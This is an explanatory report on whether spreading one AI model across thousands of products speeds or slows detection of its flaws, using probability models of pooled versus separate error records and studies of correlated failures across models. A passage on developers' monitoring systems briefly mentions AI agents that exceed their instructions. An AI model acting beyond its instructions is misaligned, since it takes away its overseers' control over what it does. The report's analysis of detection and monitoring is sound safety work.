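# Does spreading an AI model across thousands of products speed or slow the discovery of its flaws?

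## The question and the two opposing answers

Only a few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, so many others pay to use one. The company that trains a model and offers it to others is its developer, and an organisation that builds the model into its own product or work is a deployer. A bank's help desk, a law firm's document search and a programmer's coding assistant can all run on the same model under different brand names. A model-wide flaw is a fault in the model, or in the shared systems that serve it, that can appear in all three and in thousands of other products.

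People disagree about whether spreading a model across thousands of products speeds or slows the discovery of its flaws. One view is that thousands of organisations using the model in different ways will run into a flaw quickly, and someone will recognise it. The other is that each organisation sees only a few bad outputs, puts them down to bad luck, and cannot know that a thousand others have seen the same thing.

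### One model behind many products

Deployers usually reach the model through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection over which one company's software sends requests to another's. When a customer types a question into an online shop's support chatbot, for example, the shop's software adds its own standing instructions, and perhaps a page or two of its returns policy, and sends it all to the developer's servers. The model runs there and produces a reply, which the shop's software displays, sometimes after checking it with its own filter. The shop never holds a copy of the model. It pays by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a price of $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million tokens received for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the developer Anthropic.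 Because the model runs on the developer's servers, a fault that arises there can reach every product that calls the model, even if no deployer has changed anything.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, reported that 4 million software builders had made something with its technology and that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute. Many deployers do not deal with the developer directly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, resell Anthropic's models, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. A single product can also involve several organisations. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and specialist knowledge. The user's own settings shape the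 replies further.

Under this arrangement, the end user sees one conversation. The deployer sees its own product's traffic and any complaints about it, but nothing from other deployers' products. Only the developer, or a cloud company acting in its place, handles requests from many deployers, and privacy terms limit how much of that traffic it can read afterward.

These terms differ a good deal. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days to watch for abuse. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs through zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. It keeps for up to two years any material that its classifiers flag as a breach of its usage policy, and for five years anything a customer attaches to a bug report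 or a thumbs-down. For Anthropic's most capable models, its *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days' retention by default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers. The developer does not always hold the retained data, however. When customers use these same models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, keeps the prompts and replies and may review them. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS does not share customers' content with the companies that make the models.

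Developers may come to see even less of how their models are used. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described the two companies as diverging over data retention. Within two weeks, however, Anthropic had announced that customers would be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and receive the alerts themselves. OpenAI's system likewise sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Both companies designed these systems mainly to catch misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials, and AI agents that exceed their instructions. If accounting software misreported a figure to an honest user, probably neither system would raise an alert.

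### What "detected" can mean

Suppose the shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong deadline for returning a coat because of a flaw in the model. Five things have to happen before anyone knows about the flaw.

1. Somebody sees the bad output. This is less certain than it sounds, since software often passes a model's answer straight to other software and no person reads it.
2. Somebody judges it to be a fault. A customer who does not know the right deadline cannot do this.
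3. Somebody traces the fault to the shared model, having ruled out the shop's instructions, an out-of-date policy page and the customer's own wording.
4. Somebody reports it outside the shop, normally to the developer.
5. Somebody connects that report with reports from other deployers and recognises one flaw behind them.

Events may happen in a different order. A deployer may report a fault it cannot explain, and the developer may trace the cause only after a dozen similar reports.

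Neumann and Singh explain that flaws are hard to trace because the developer, the deployer and the user each add instructions, filters or data, which can strengthen, cancel or distort one another. They compare the result to a blended soup in which a diner can taste that something is off but can't reliably identify the ingredient, and the problem may be the combination. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many independent researchers who find flaws do not report them, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several. They point to a lack of legal protection and to companies that offer only an email address for reports. They propose a central body that would receive reports in a standard form and pass them to every company concerned.

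A journalist who writes that users "detected" a flaw within hours may mean only that someone posted a strange reply. An engineer may use the same word to mean that the developer confirmed a common cause weeks later. The more useful measure is the detection lag, the time from when a flaw first appears in use to when it is recognized as a flaw of the shared model. The lag continues even after a hundred people have seen a bad output and dismissed it.

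Spreading a model across more products can speed some steps in discovering a flaw and slow others. People have more occasions to see a bad output, so the first sighting very likely comes sooner. More of them also have the expertise to judge the output, such as pharmacists and tax advisers. But tracing the flaw to the model is harder, because each deployer has its own instructions and data to suspect first. Reports are also scattered across support desks, cloud resellers and public forums, so anyone trying to connect them has more places to look.

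The answer also depends heavily on the comparison. If a model gains a thousand new deployers and existing deployers use it as much as before, each existing deployer still has as much evidence of flaws, and the total grows. If the same amount of use moves from one large product to a thousand small ones, the total stays the same and each product produces only a tiny part of it. People who think spreading a model speeds discovery tend to have the first case in mind, and those who think it slows discovery the second.

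### Conspicuous, statistical and rare flaws

The kind of flaw matters as much as the step. A support chatbot, a document summariser and a coding tool, for example, might all run on the same model.

A conspicuous flaw is one that a person can recognise from a single bad output. If a chatbot answers a customer's question about a parcel by repeating one word for a whole page, the customer can tell from that answer alone that something has broken.

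A statistical flaw shows only as a higher rate of errors that also occur without it. For example, the summariser might always have misstated a figure in about one summary in a hundred, and after an update do so in about two in a hundred. Each bad summary looks like those from before the update, so a reader who proves that one is wrong still can't tell from it whether the model has become worse. To find that out, someone has to count the errors and know the earlier rate.

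A rare flaw appears very seldom, or only under particular conditions. The coding tool might write sound login pages for years and leave out the password check only when a project uses one outdated software library. Most deployers will never encounter the flaw, however carefully they look. A rare flaw can also have either of the other properties. The missing password check might be obvious to anyone who reads the code, or it might be the kind of mistake programmers make anyway.

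### The many-eyes argument

The many-eyes argument is that more independent users and reviewers find a flaw sooner. Its best-known statement comes from software. The programmer Eric Raymond first presented *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* in May 1997 as an attempt to explain why Linux worked. Volunteers around the world had built this operating system in their spare time, under the loose direction of Linus Torvalds. Like most of his profession, Raymond had believed that software this complex needed a small team, long testing and infrequent releases. Torvalds did the opposite, and in the early days he sometimes released a new version more than once a day.

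In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond summed up the lesson in a line programmers still repeat, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and named it Linus's Law. His more careful version was that, with enough testers and fellow programmers, somebody will soon pin down almost any problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. Adding users helps partly because they differ. Each one strains the program in a different way and brings different tools and habits, which raises the chance that someone will easily understand a bug that baffles everyone else. Raymond also argued that the work divides well because people hunting for bugs need to talk to a coordinating developer but hardly at all to one another.

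Torvalds objected to an early version of the law. He said that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and he thought finding it was the bigger challenge. Raymond accepted the correction but held that finding and understanding a problem both usually happen fast. His main evidence was that so many people were changing Linux that undiscovered bugs would have made it collapse if the law were false. That argument relies on one successful project, and researchers have since tested the claim more directly.

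The argument has force when applied to AI models. Laboratory testers can try only the situations they think of, while deployers use the models on hospital notes, Welsh tenancy agreements and forty-year-old accounting code. Developers therefore argue that wide release reveals flaws that laboratory tests miss. Neumann and Singh lend this some support, although their paper is mostly about how little anyone can see. They observe that tests before release usually cover the uses testers expect and can miss interactions that arise only when a system operates alongside others. Longpre and Appel add that developers who lack regular reports from users will miss important flaws and fix others more slowly. It is hard to see what could replace a large and varied body of users, especially for finding rare flaws.

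But Raymond's account also includes conditions that an API does not obviously meet. His contributors chose to take part and were interested enough to learn how the program worked and try to fix it. They could read the source code, whereas a deployer's staff can examine only the model's inputs and outputs, and most of them have another job to do. Raymond also assumed that there was a coordinating developer everyone could write to.

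### The small-slice argument

According to the small-slice argument, each deployer sees too few cases to recognise a shared pattern. Neumann and Singh make a similar point about tracing causes through a chain of components. They write that typically each party sees only the portion it manages and no party can observe the whole. The other half of the argument is about counting cases, as the summariser illustrates.

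Suppose a law firm checks 200 of a model's summaries a week, and the model's error rate rises from 1% to 2%. The firm should now expect four errors a week instead of two. But even at the old rate, chance alone would produce four or more errors in about one week in seven, so a partner who notices four has little reason to blame the model. She is more likely to blame a badly scanned contract, which is sensible given the evidence she has. Now suppose a thousand such firms put their checks into a pooled record, where one party can examine cases or outputs from many deployers together. The weekly total rises from about 2,000 errors to about 4,000, which is far too large an increase to be chance. The firms already had all this evidence before pooling it, but none had enough to detect the change alone. Adding another thousand firms that keep their records to themselves would not help any firm detect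 it.

Developers reason in much the same way about misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, whereas the company's existing checks for customers with zero retention judged each interaction alone. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more bluntly that to catch the most sophisticated misuse, a company has to store data long enough to correlate it across time and accounts. Anthropic adopted its 30-day rule even though, Axios reported, it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put business at risk. Unlike a flaw, an attacker who spreads his work over many sessions is trying to hide, but both are hard to detect because no single exchange contains enough evidence.

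The small-slice argument has limits too. It barely applies to conspicuous flaws, which a single case can reveal. It is weaker for a deployer with millions of users, who would see enough cases to notice a doubled error rate within days. It also depends on nobody keeping a pooled record, though the developer could often keep one.

### Why detection matters for a warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that leads people who can act on a danger to take it seriously. Writers on AI risk dispute which events qualify, but on any account somebody has to recognise the event as a sign of the danger. Suppose a flaw in one model does moderate harm in 500 products that use it, and each of the 500 deployers apologises to its customers, rewrites its instructions to the model and moves on. The combined harm might be enough to alarm a regulator or the developer's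 board, but both hear only of scattered mishaps, and the flaw stays in the model.

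## Probability models of separate observers and a pooled record

The example of the law firm that checked 200 summaries a week illustrated the small-slice argument for one flaw and one size of deployer. Simple probability models extend the argument to other flaws and other ways of dividing a model's use. The most basic ones assume that all deployers are the same size, that errors occur independently, and that someone checks every output. Real products violate all three assumptions, some of them badly.

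### One recognisable bad output

Suppose a conspicuous flaw spoils one reply in a million, and a person who receives a spoiled reply has a one-in-twenty chance of recognising it as a fault of the model. Any given reply then has a 1 in 20 million chance of exposing the flaw, so on average it takes 20 million replies. If the model produces 10 million replies a day, the expected wait is two days. In symbols, with a flaw rate f, a chance of recognition r and total use of V replies a day, it is

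1 / (f × r × V) days.

The number of deployers does not appear in this formula, so the wait is two days whether one product carries all the traffic or 10,000 products share it.

Spreading a model therefore helps only if it changes one of the three quantities. More use raises V. Doubling the traffic halves the wait, but people still receive 20 bad outputs on average before someone recognises one.

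Varied inputs matter most when a flaw is rare. Suppose only one deployer in a thousand ever sends the kind of request that triggers it, such as one involving the outdated software library that led the coding tool to omit a password check. A single deployer has a 0.1% chance of ever triggering the flaw, however heavy its traffic. Among 1,000 dissimilar deployers, the chance that at least one triggers it is 63%, and among 3,000 it is 95%. A thousand shops running near-identical support chatbots would together have a chance barely above 0.1%.

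Variety of expertise affects r, the share of bad outputs that readers recognise. Suppose readers recognise 19% of bad outputs in half of all products and only 1% in the other half. If all use is in one product picked at random, the average wait until a reader recognises a bad output is about 5 bad outputs if the product is from the first half and 100 if it is from the second, or 53 overall. If the use is spread across many products, readers recognise 10% of bad outputs on average and the wait falls to 10. One product full of experts would do better than either. Raymond argued that extra users help partly because they differ. In this model, when total use is fixed, the whole benefit of spreading it comes from those differences.

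### Waiting for a second or third case

Few people blame the model for a single odd reply. Suppose that N deployers use the model equally often, and that each starts to suspect it only after receiving k bad outputs itself, all showing the same peculiar fault. How many bad outputs must the deployers receive in total before any one of them has k?

This is a version of the birthday problem, which asks how many people must gather before two of them share a birthday. Deployers take the place of days in the year, and bad outputs take the place of people. After m bad outputs, there are roughly m^k / k! ways to pick a set of k. All k outputs in a set belong to one deployer only if every output after the first lands where the first one did, which has probability 1 / N^(k−1). The expected number of matching sets is therefore

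λ = m^k / (k! × N^(k−1)).

When N is large, matches are rare and almost independent of one another, so the chance that there are none yet is about e^(−λ). *Bootstrap percolation on products of cycles and complete graphs* (2015), a mathematics paper that needs this result along the way, proves it for a fixed k and a large N, provided m is not too large. The expected wait is the sum, over every m from zero upward, of the chance that nobody has reached k by then. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

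expected total ≈ Γ(1 + 1/k) × (k!)^(1/k) × N^((k−1)/k).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Here it only supplies a constant, about 0.89 for both k = 2 and k = 3.

With 10,000 deployers, the formula gives 125 bad outputs when k = 2 and 753 when k = 3. *On (Multi)-Collision Times* (Schulte-Geers, 2014), a study of the work needed to attack cryptographic hash functions, derives further terms that raise these figures to 126 and 770. Someone reading a pooled record would need 2 or 3 bad outputs, respectively.

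| Equal deployers | Total bad outputs before one deployer has 2 | Total before one deployer has 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 13 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 126 | 770 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,254 | 16,300 |

The totals grow more slowly than the number of deployers, so the result depends on whether spreading a model divides its existing use or adds to it. Suppose first that the flaw produces a fixed total of 100 bad outputs a day. If one product carries all the traffic, its deployer sees a second case after 29 minutes on average. If 10,000 products share the traffic, it takes 1.3 days for any deployer to see a second case and 7.7 days for any to see a third.

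Now suppose a deployer begins alone and sees one bad output every 100 days on average, so it waits an average of 200 days to see two. If 9,999 similar deployers then join it, each with the same amount of its own traffic, the first of the 10,000 to see two bad outputs does so after 1.3 days on average. This scenario ends in the same state as the previous one, with 10,000 separate deployers, and a pooled record would still cut the average wait from 1.3 days to 29 minutes.

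Even the 1.3 days is only the time to a first suspicion, when one deployer has two cases and about 124 others have one each.

### A small rise in the error rate

Counting to k works only when the bad outputs look different from ordinary mistakes. To detect a statistical flaw, a deployer has to compare error rates instead.

Suppose a flaw raises the share of wrong outputs from 2% to 2.2%. A deployer checks n outputs and sets a line for the error rate, chosen so that a sound model would cross it only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test. The deployer also wants an 80% chance that the flawed model crosses the line, which is the test's power. Write p₀ and p₁ for the two error rates, and σ₀ and σ₁ for the spread of a single observation under each, where σ = √(p(1 − p)). The observed rate scatters around its true value with a standard deviation of σ/√n. The line must lie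 1.645 of these standard deviations above p₀ to hold false alarms to 5%, and p₁ must lie 0.842 of its own standard deviations above the line to give 80% power. Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 σ₀ + 0.842 σ₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)².

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter, two-sided version to calculate how many items are needed to distinguish a real change in an AI judge's verdicts from random variation. A rise from 5% to 10% needs about 185 items. Here σ₀ is 0.140, σ₁ is 0.147 and the gap is 0.002, so n is about 31,300. It is this large mainly because the gap is so small, since halving the gap roughly quadruples n. The law firm whose error rate doubled from 1% to 2% would need about 790 checked summaries, or four weeks' work.

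A deployer that makes 1,000 calls a day and checks every output reaches 31,300 checked outputs in 31 days. A thousand such deployers with a pooled record reach that total in 45 minutes, by which time the flaw has caused about 63 errors that would not otherwise have happened. If they keep separate records and each takes the full 31 days, they receive about 62,600 extra errors in total. The harm is a thousand times greater because each of the thousand deployers separately collects evidence that one set of cases could have supplied. After the 31 days, one deployer in five will still have missed the flaw.

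### Alarms instead of records

Deployers may be unwilling or legally unable to share their customers' text, but each of the thousand deployers could check its 1,000 outputs for one day and report only yes or no on whether it saw suspiciously many errors. A sound model produces 20 errors a day on average and reaches 28 or more on 5.1% of days, so 28 is a convenient threshold for answering yes. The flawed model reaches that threshold on 12.0% of days.

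Such an alarm is weak evidence of a flaw for any one deployer. If the model were sound and each deployer checked it daily, 79% of deployers would raise at least one false alarm in a 30-day month. If a flaw of this size were present on one day in a hundred, only about 2% of a deployer's alarms would fall on a day when the flaw was present. Staff could reasonably learn to ignore these alarms. They could set a stricter threshold, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the required sample from 31,300 outputs to 77,300, and the wait from 31 days to 77.

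Someone who counts the alarms from all thousand deployers can reliably tell the flawed model from a sound one in a single day. A sound model sets off about 51 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of 7, while the flawed model sets off about 120, which is ten standard deviations higher. If the counter investigates whenever 85 or more alarms arrive in a day, they would investigate a sound model less than once in 10,000 days and miss the flaw on less than one day in 1,000. One day's results from about 84 deployers would give as much assurance as a single deployer gets from a month of checking.

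Whoever counts the alarms does need to know how many deployers were looking. A total of 120 alarms points to a flaw if 1,000 deployers were looking, but a sound model would produce that many if 2,400 were. A developer's inbox for bug reports contains alarms but no record of the deployers who looked and found nothing, so the developer can easily mistake a growing customer base for a worsening model, or the reverse. The calculation also assumes that deployers report their alarms, which depends on their staff and incentives.

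Engineers have studied this arrangement, called decentralised detection, for decades. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended the classical theory of detection to groups of sensors that each hold part of the evidence. According to *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007), the practical interest at the time was in radar stations spread over a wide area. Moving data was expensive, so designers had each station compress its observations before sending them.

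Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* reviews the standard model, in which each sensor makes an observation and sends one of a few possible messages to a fusion centre, which makes the final decision. If the observations are independent given the true hypothesis, each sensor does best by applying a threshold to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable its observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a deployer counting errors, this ratio rises with the count, so the deployer's best yes-or-no rule is to raise an alarm when the count exceeds a certain number.

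It is less obvious which number to choose. Tsitsiklis warns that the messages that serve the centre best can be very poor local decisions, as the worked example shows. Suppose deployers say yes whenever they see more than 20 errors. With a sound model, 441 of the thousand now raise a false alarm, which would make this an absurd rule for any one company. With the flawed model, 615 say yes. The difference is 11 standard deviations, slightly better than the strict rule's ten. *One-bit Decentralized Detection with a Rao Test for Multisensor Fusion* (2013) similarly finds that, for sensors in general, the best threshold under many kinds of noise is zero in the limit, so each sensor reports only whether its reading was positive or negative.

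A day of fully pooled records would show 2,000 extra errors, or 14 standard deviations of 140 errors each. Evidence grows with the square of the number of standard deviations, so the strict alarms preserve about half of the evidence in the full records, and the loose ones about 60%. Chamberland and Veeravalli describe the same pattern in most detection problems, where the first few bits of a compressed observation hold most of its information. This is encouraging for privacy, because a deployer could contribute a good deal of evidence without disclosing anything customers wrote.

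Deployers would not each need a specially designed rule either. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, analysed what happens as the number of identical sensors grows without limit. Chamberland and Veeravalli credit him with proving that, in this limit, giving every sensor the same rule does not make the chance of error shrink more slowly. In small networks, different rules can be better even for identical sensors. Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*, proved that a common rule is also close to the best for a large but finite number of sensors.

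All this theory assumes that a fusion centre exists and that the sensors have been set up to count the right thing. Deployers of a shared model would have to arrange both. The central body that Longpre and Appel proposed for flaw reports could act as a fusion centre, but it would also need a count of the deployers with nothing to report.

### One very large deployer

Schulte-Geers proved that the wait for separate observers to see a repeat tends to be longest when all shares are equal, and even modest inequality shortens it a great deal. If one deployer handles 10% of a model's use, it receives a tenth of the bad outputs, so on average it has its second after 20 in total and its third after 30. One of the other 9,999 deployers may reach a second or third sooner, so the expected totals fall from 126 and 770 to at most 20 and 30.

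Schulte-Geers and Waggoner (2022), in *Balls and Bins*, give a general limit for any pattern of shares. If pᵢ is deployer i's share, the expected total is at most

k / (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_N^k)^(1/k).

Suppose the second-largest of 10,000 deployers has half as much use as the largest, the third-largest has a third as much as the largest, and so on. The largest then has about 10% of total use, and the limit is 15 bad outputs for a second case and 28 for a third. Even a deployer with 1.6% of total use would, on average, reach a second case as soon as whichever of 10,000 equal deployers got there first. For a third case, 0.4% would be enough.

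The same holds for the statistical flaw. If the model handles a million calls a day and one deployer makes 100,000 of them, that deployer alone can detect the rise from 2% to 2.2% in about seven and a half hours. By then, the flaw will have caused about 630 extra errors across all products. That is ten times as many as with a pooled record, but a hundredth of the number the small deployers would receive while each waited a month.

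This holds only if the large deployer pools its own cases and the flaw appears in its product. A company with 500 support agents who each close their own tickets counts here as 500 small deployers. A flaw's frequency can also differ from one product to another, and a large online retailer would not help find a fault confined to Welsh tenancy agreements.

### A base rate that nobody knows and that will not stay still

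The figure of 31,300 applies to a deployer that already knows its normal error rate is 2%. A deployer that has to estimate that rate from its own past outputs needs about 63,600 checked outputs from before the change and the same number from after it. At 1,000 a day, that means 64 days of good records both before and after the change.

The model may not stay the same for that long. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities vary between requests, so the researchers flagged a change only when the shift from one day's readings to the next day's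 was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level. Even with this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, if a deployer compares 64 days with the next 64, there is about a one-in-four chance that its records include some further change.

The researchers contacted four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. But the problem may be milder for deployers that buy directly from a leading developer, since 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which anyone may download and serve, and the researchers found none in 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. The method also can't show whether a change made the answers worse. It works only where the provider discloses the probabilities,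 as 23% of the endpoints did that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models.

A deployer's error rate can drift even when the model hasn't changed, because its customers start asking harder questions or its staff rewrite a policy page. If the rate normally drifts by 0.2 percentage points, the drift is as large as the flaw's effect, and the company can't separate the two however much it checks its own records. Pooling can separate them if a thousand deployers' rates drift independently, because their average then moves by less than 0.01 points. The earlier comparison therefore overstated how well separate observers do in this respect.

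### Errors that come together

Errors within one company are often related. Suppose a deployer's 1,000 daily outputs come from 100 templates, each used ten times, and the ten outputs from a template are either all right or all wrong. The deployer has only 100 independent observations a day and needs 313 days instead of 31. With the same grouping, the pooled record also takes ten times as long, seven and a half hours instead of 45 minutes.

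Errors that rise and fall together across companies are a more serious problem for pooling. Tax season might bring harder questions to many products at once, or a cloud company's outage might cut off the documents that they all look up. Suppose such a shared disturbance typically moves every deployer's error rate by 0.1 points, half the size of the flaw. The flaw then stands out by at most two standard deviations, however many deployers contribute, rather than the 14 that a day of pooled records had seemed to provide. The yes-or-no scheme does no better, because one such disturbance raises the expected number of alarms from 51 to about 80 even when nothing is wrong with the model.

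Decentralised detection theory offers limited help here. Tsitsiklis concedes that the independence assumption can be fairly restrictive, and Chamberland and Veeravalli note that it may fail when sensors are exposed to the same outside noise. Sanjari and colleagues report that, for dependent observations, there is still no general method that can compute the best rules in reasonable time. A practical remedy is to compare deployers of the suspect model with deployers of a different one over the same days. Tax season would affect both groups, while a flaw in the suspect model would affect only the first.

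Pooling can also hide a flaw that is concentrated in a few products. Suppose the error rate doubles, from 2% to 4%, at only ten of the thousand deployers. The pooled record gains 200 errors in a day, too few to stand out against a standard deviation of 140. Yet each of the ten affected deployers sees about 40 errors instead of the usual 20. About five of them will reach 40 on a given day, whereas with a sound model there is only about a 4% chance that any of the thousand would. Whoever keeps the pooled record can find this flaw easily, but only if the record shows which deployer each case came from.

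Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found the same trade-off while testing whether a cheaper way of running a model had damaged it. In their simulations, pooling all the test questions worked best when the damage was spread across subjects, while looking for the single largest drop worked best when only one subject was affected. They suggest running both tests and a compromise between them, and treating a positive result from any of the three as a warning, though this somewhat raises the risk of a false alarm.

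### Outputs that nobody checks

The most generous assumption is that somebody checks every output. If deployers check only one output in a hundred, a deployer with 1,000 calls a day needs more than eight years to detect the rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.2%. Pooling the records cuts this to about three days, during which the flaw causes about 6,300 extra errors.

Many deployers would rely on complaints instead. If customers report one wrong answer in twenty, complaints rise from 0.10% of outputs to 0.11%. A single deployer needs about 640 days to be confident of the increase, while a thousand deployers with a pooled record need 15 hours. But the complaint rate also depends on customers. A redesigned feedback button that made people 10% more likely to complain would produce the same rise.

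A developer can avoid both problems by asking the model the same questions, with known answers, before and after a change. Kübler and colleagues count only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, then test whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. Because both versions answer identical questions, much of the random variation cancels. For typical figures in their field, the method needs roughly a fifth as many questions as a comparison that ignores the pairing. With about 20,000 questions, they detected a drop of 0.3 percentage points in the accuracy of a model whose working memory they had stored in a more compressed form. Rerunning an unchanged model, or moving it to other hardware, changed the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, and the test correctly found no significant drop. The method does not depend on deployers noticing or reporting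 anything, but it finds only the faults that affect answers to the developer's own questions.

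## Experiments on how one model's flaw appears in different products

The calculations above assume that a flaw in a shared model causes errors in many of the products built on it, and that those errors look similar enough for someone to count them together. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but mostly one part at a time and on models older than today's best.

### Do products built on one model fail together?

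Researchers first studied shared failures by asking whether different systems fail the same people. If every employer in a city screens applicants with similar software, they may all reject the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenisation and measures it as a ratio. The ratio is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. If two systems each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 1%. If the actual share is 3%, the ratio is 3.

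In one experiment, researchers trained sets of models for different tasks, such as predicting from US census records whether someone had a job or had health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in others each model learned from a separate sample. The error rates were almost identical, but the models that shared data generally made errors about more of the same people.

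In a second experiment, closer to the position of deployers, the researchers adapted one large pretrained model to several tasks, with mixed results. When the tasks were to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models with a shared base, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of one small photo collection. Among models with a shared base, those that left the base unchanged overlapped more in their failures than those that retrained all of it, for both images and text. A deployer that calls a model through an API also leaves it unchanged, so this comparison suggests that products sharing a model would tend to fail together, although sorting photographs is very different from answering customers.

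In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined records of nine commercial services, from companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, tested on eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022. On one set of spoken commands, three services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. All eleven datasets had more shared failures than independence would predict. Updates did little to reduce them. When Amazon's service for judging the tone of reviews improved between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 303 answers, and at least one of its two rivals had been right in every case. Across all the improvements, cases where every service had been wrong made up 27% of the errors available to fix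 but only about 10% of the fixes.

These were narrow systems that labelled pictures, recordings or reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models, covering more than 350. The researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of questions, with three wrong options each, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a harder set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Pairs agreed more when they shared a developer or an underlying design, and two of Meta's Llama models with a common base agreed on 97% of their joint errors. But accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had built them to different designs. When both were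 wrong, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms used models picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent rankings would have left out about 0.3%. Whether such overlap is unjust is disputed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single algorithm makes total exclusion more likely, and they distrust the popular analogy with a farm that plants one crop. That dispute is separate from the discovery of flaws, which depends on how many products contain evidence of the same fault.

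Agreement between rival models weakens the earlier suggestion to compare deployers of a suspect model with deployers of another one. The comparison removes the effects of tax season, but also any fault the two models share. Automated checking has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark others' answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The problem was worst for models from the same family.

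Later work suggests that buying from several suppliers offers less protection than it seems to. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the number of providers may also overstate a system's variety.

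A serious objection to all these figures is that models may fail many of the same questions simply because those questions are hard, as two students who have never met would. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data of Kim and colleagues with a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each question an easiness d. The chance of a right answer is σ(aθ + d), where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones and σ turns the total into a probability. After they accounted for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

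The difficulty scores, however, came from the models' own answers. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, those models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation returned as they added other companies' models. This is because a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks hard until some other model gets it right. Jo and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the original agreement was real or a product of difficulty. A company that compares results only with other users of the same model could make the same mistake, and conclude that the task is hard when the model is at fault. Toups and colleagues had chosen not to correct for difficulty because what is hard depends on who is trying. For example, they easily named the expressions on faces that all three commercial services got wrong.

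The closest laboratory equivalent to many products built on one model is one model given different instructions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 competition problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of the same T tests, they would be expected to share FᵢFⱼ/T failures by chance. The average overlap was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed. On ordinary inputs, the overlap was 0.36 standard deviations higher for two programs by the same model than for two by different models. Using the same style of prompt instead of different ones changed the overlap by only 0.03 standard deviations.

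They also combined programs by vote. Three programs written by different models achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and three written by the same model achieved 27%. The researchers did not test the largest models then available, but the strongest ones they did test shared fewer errors with other models and still repeated their own.

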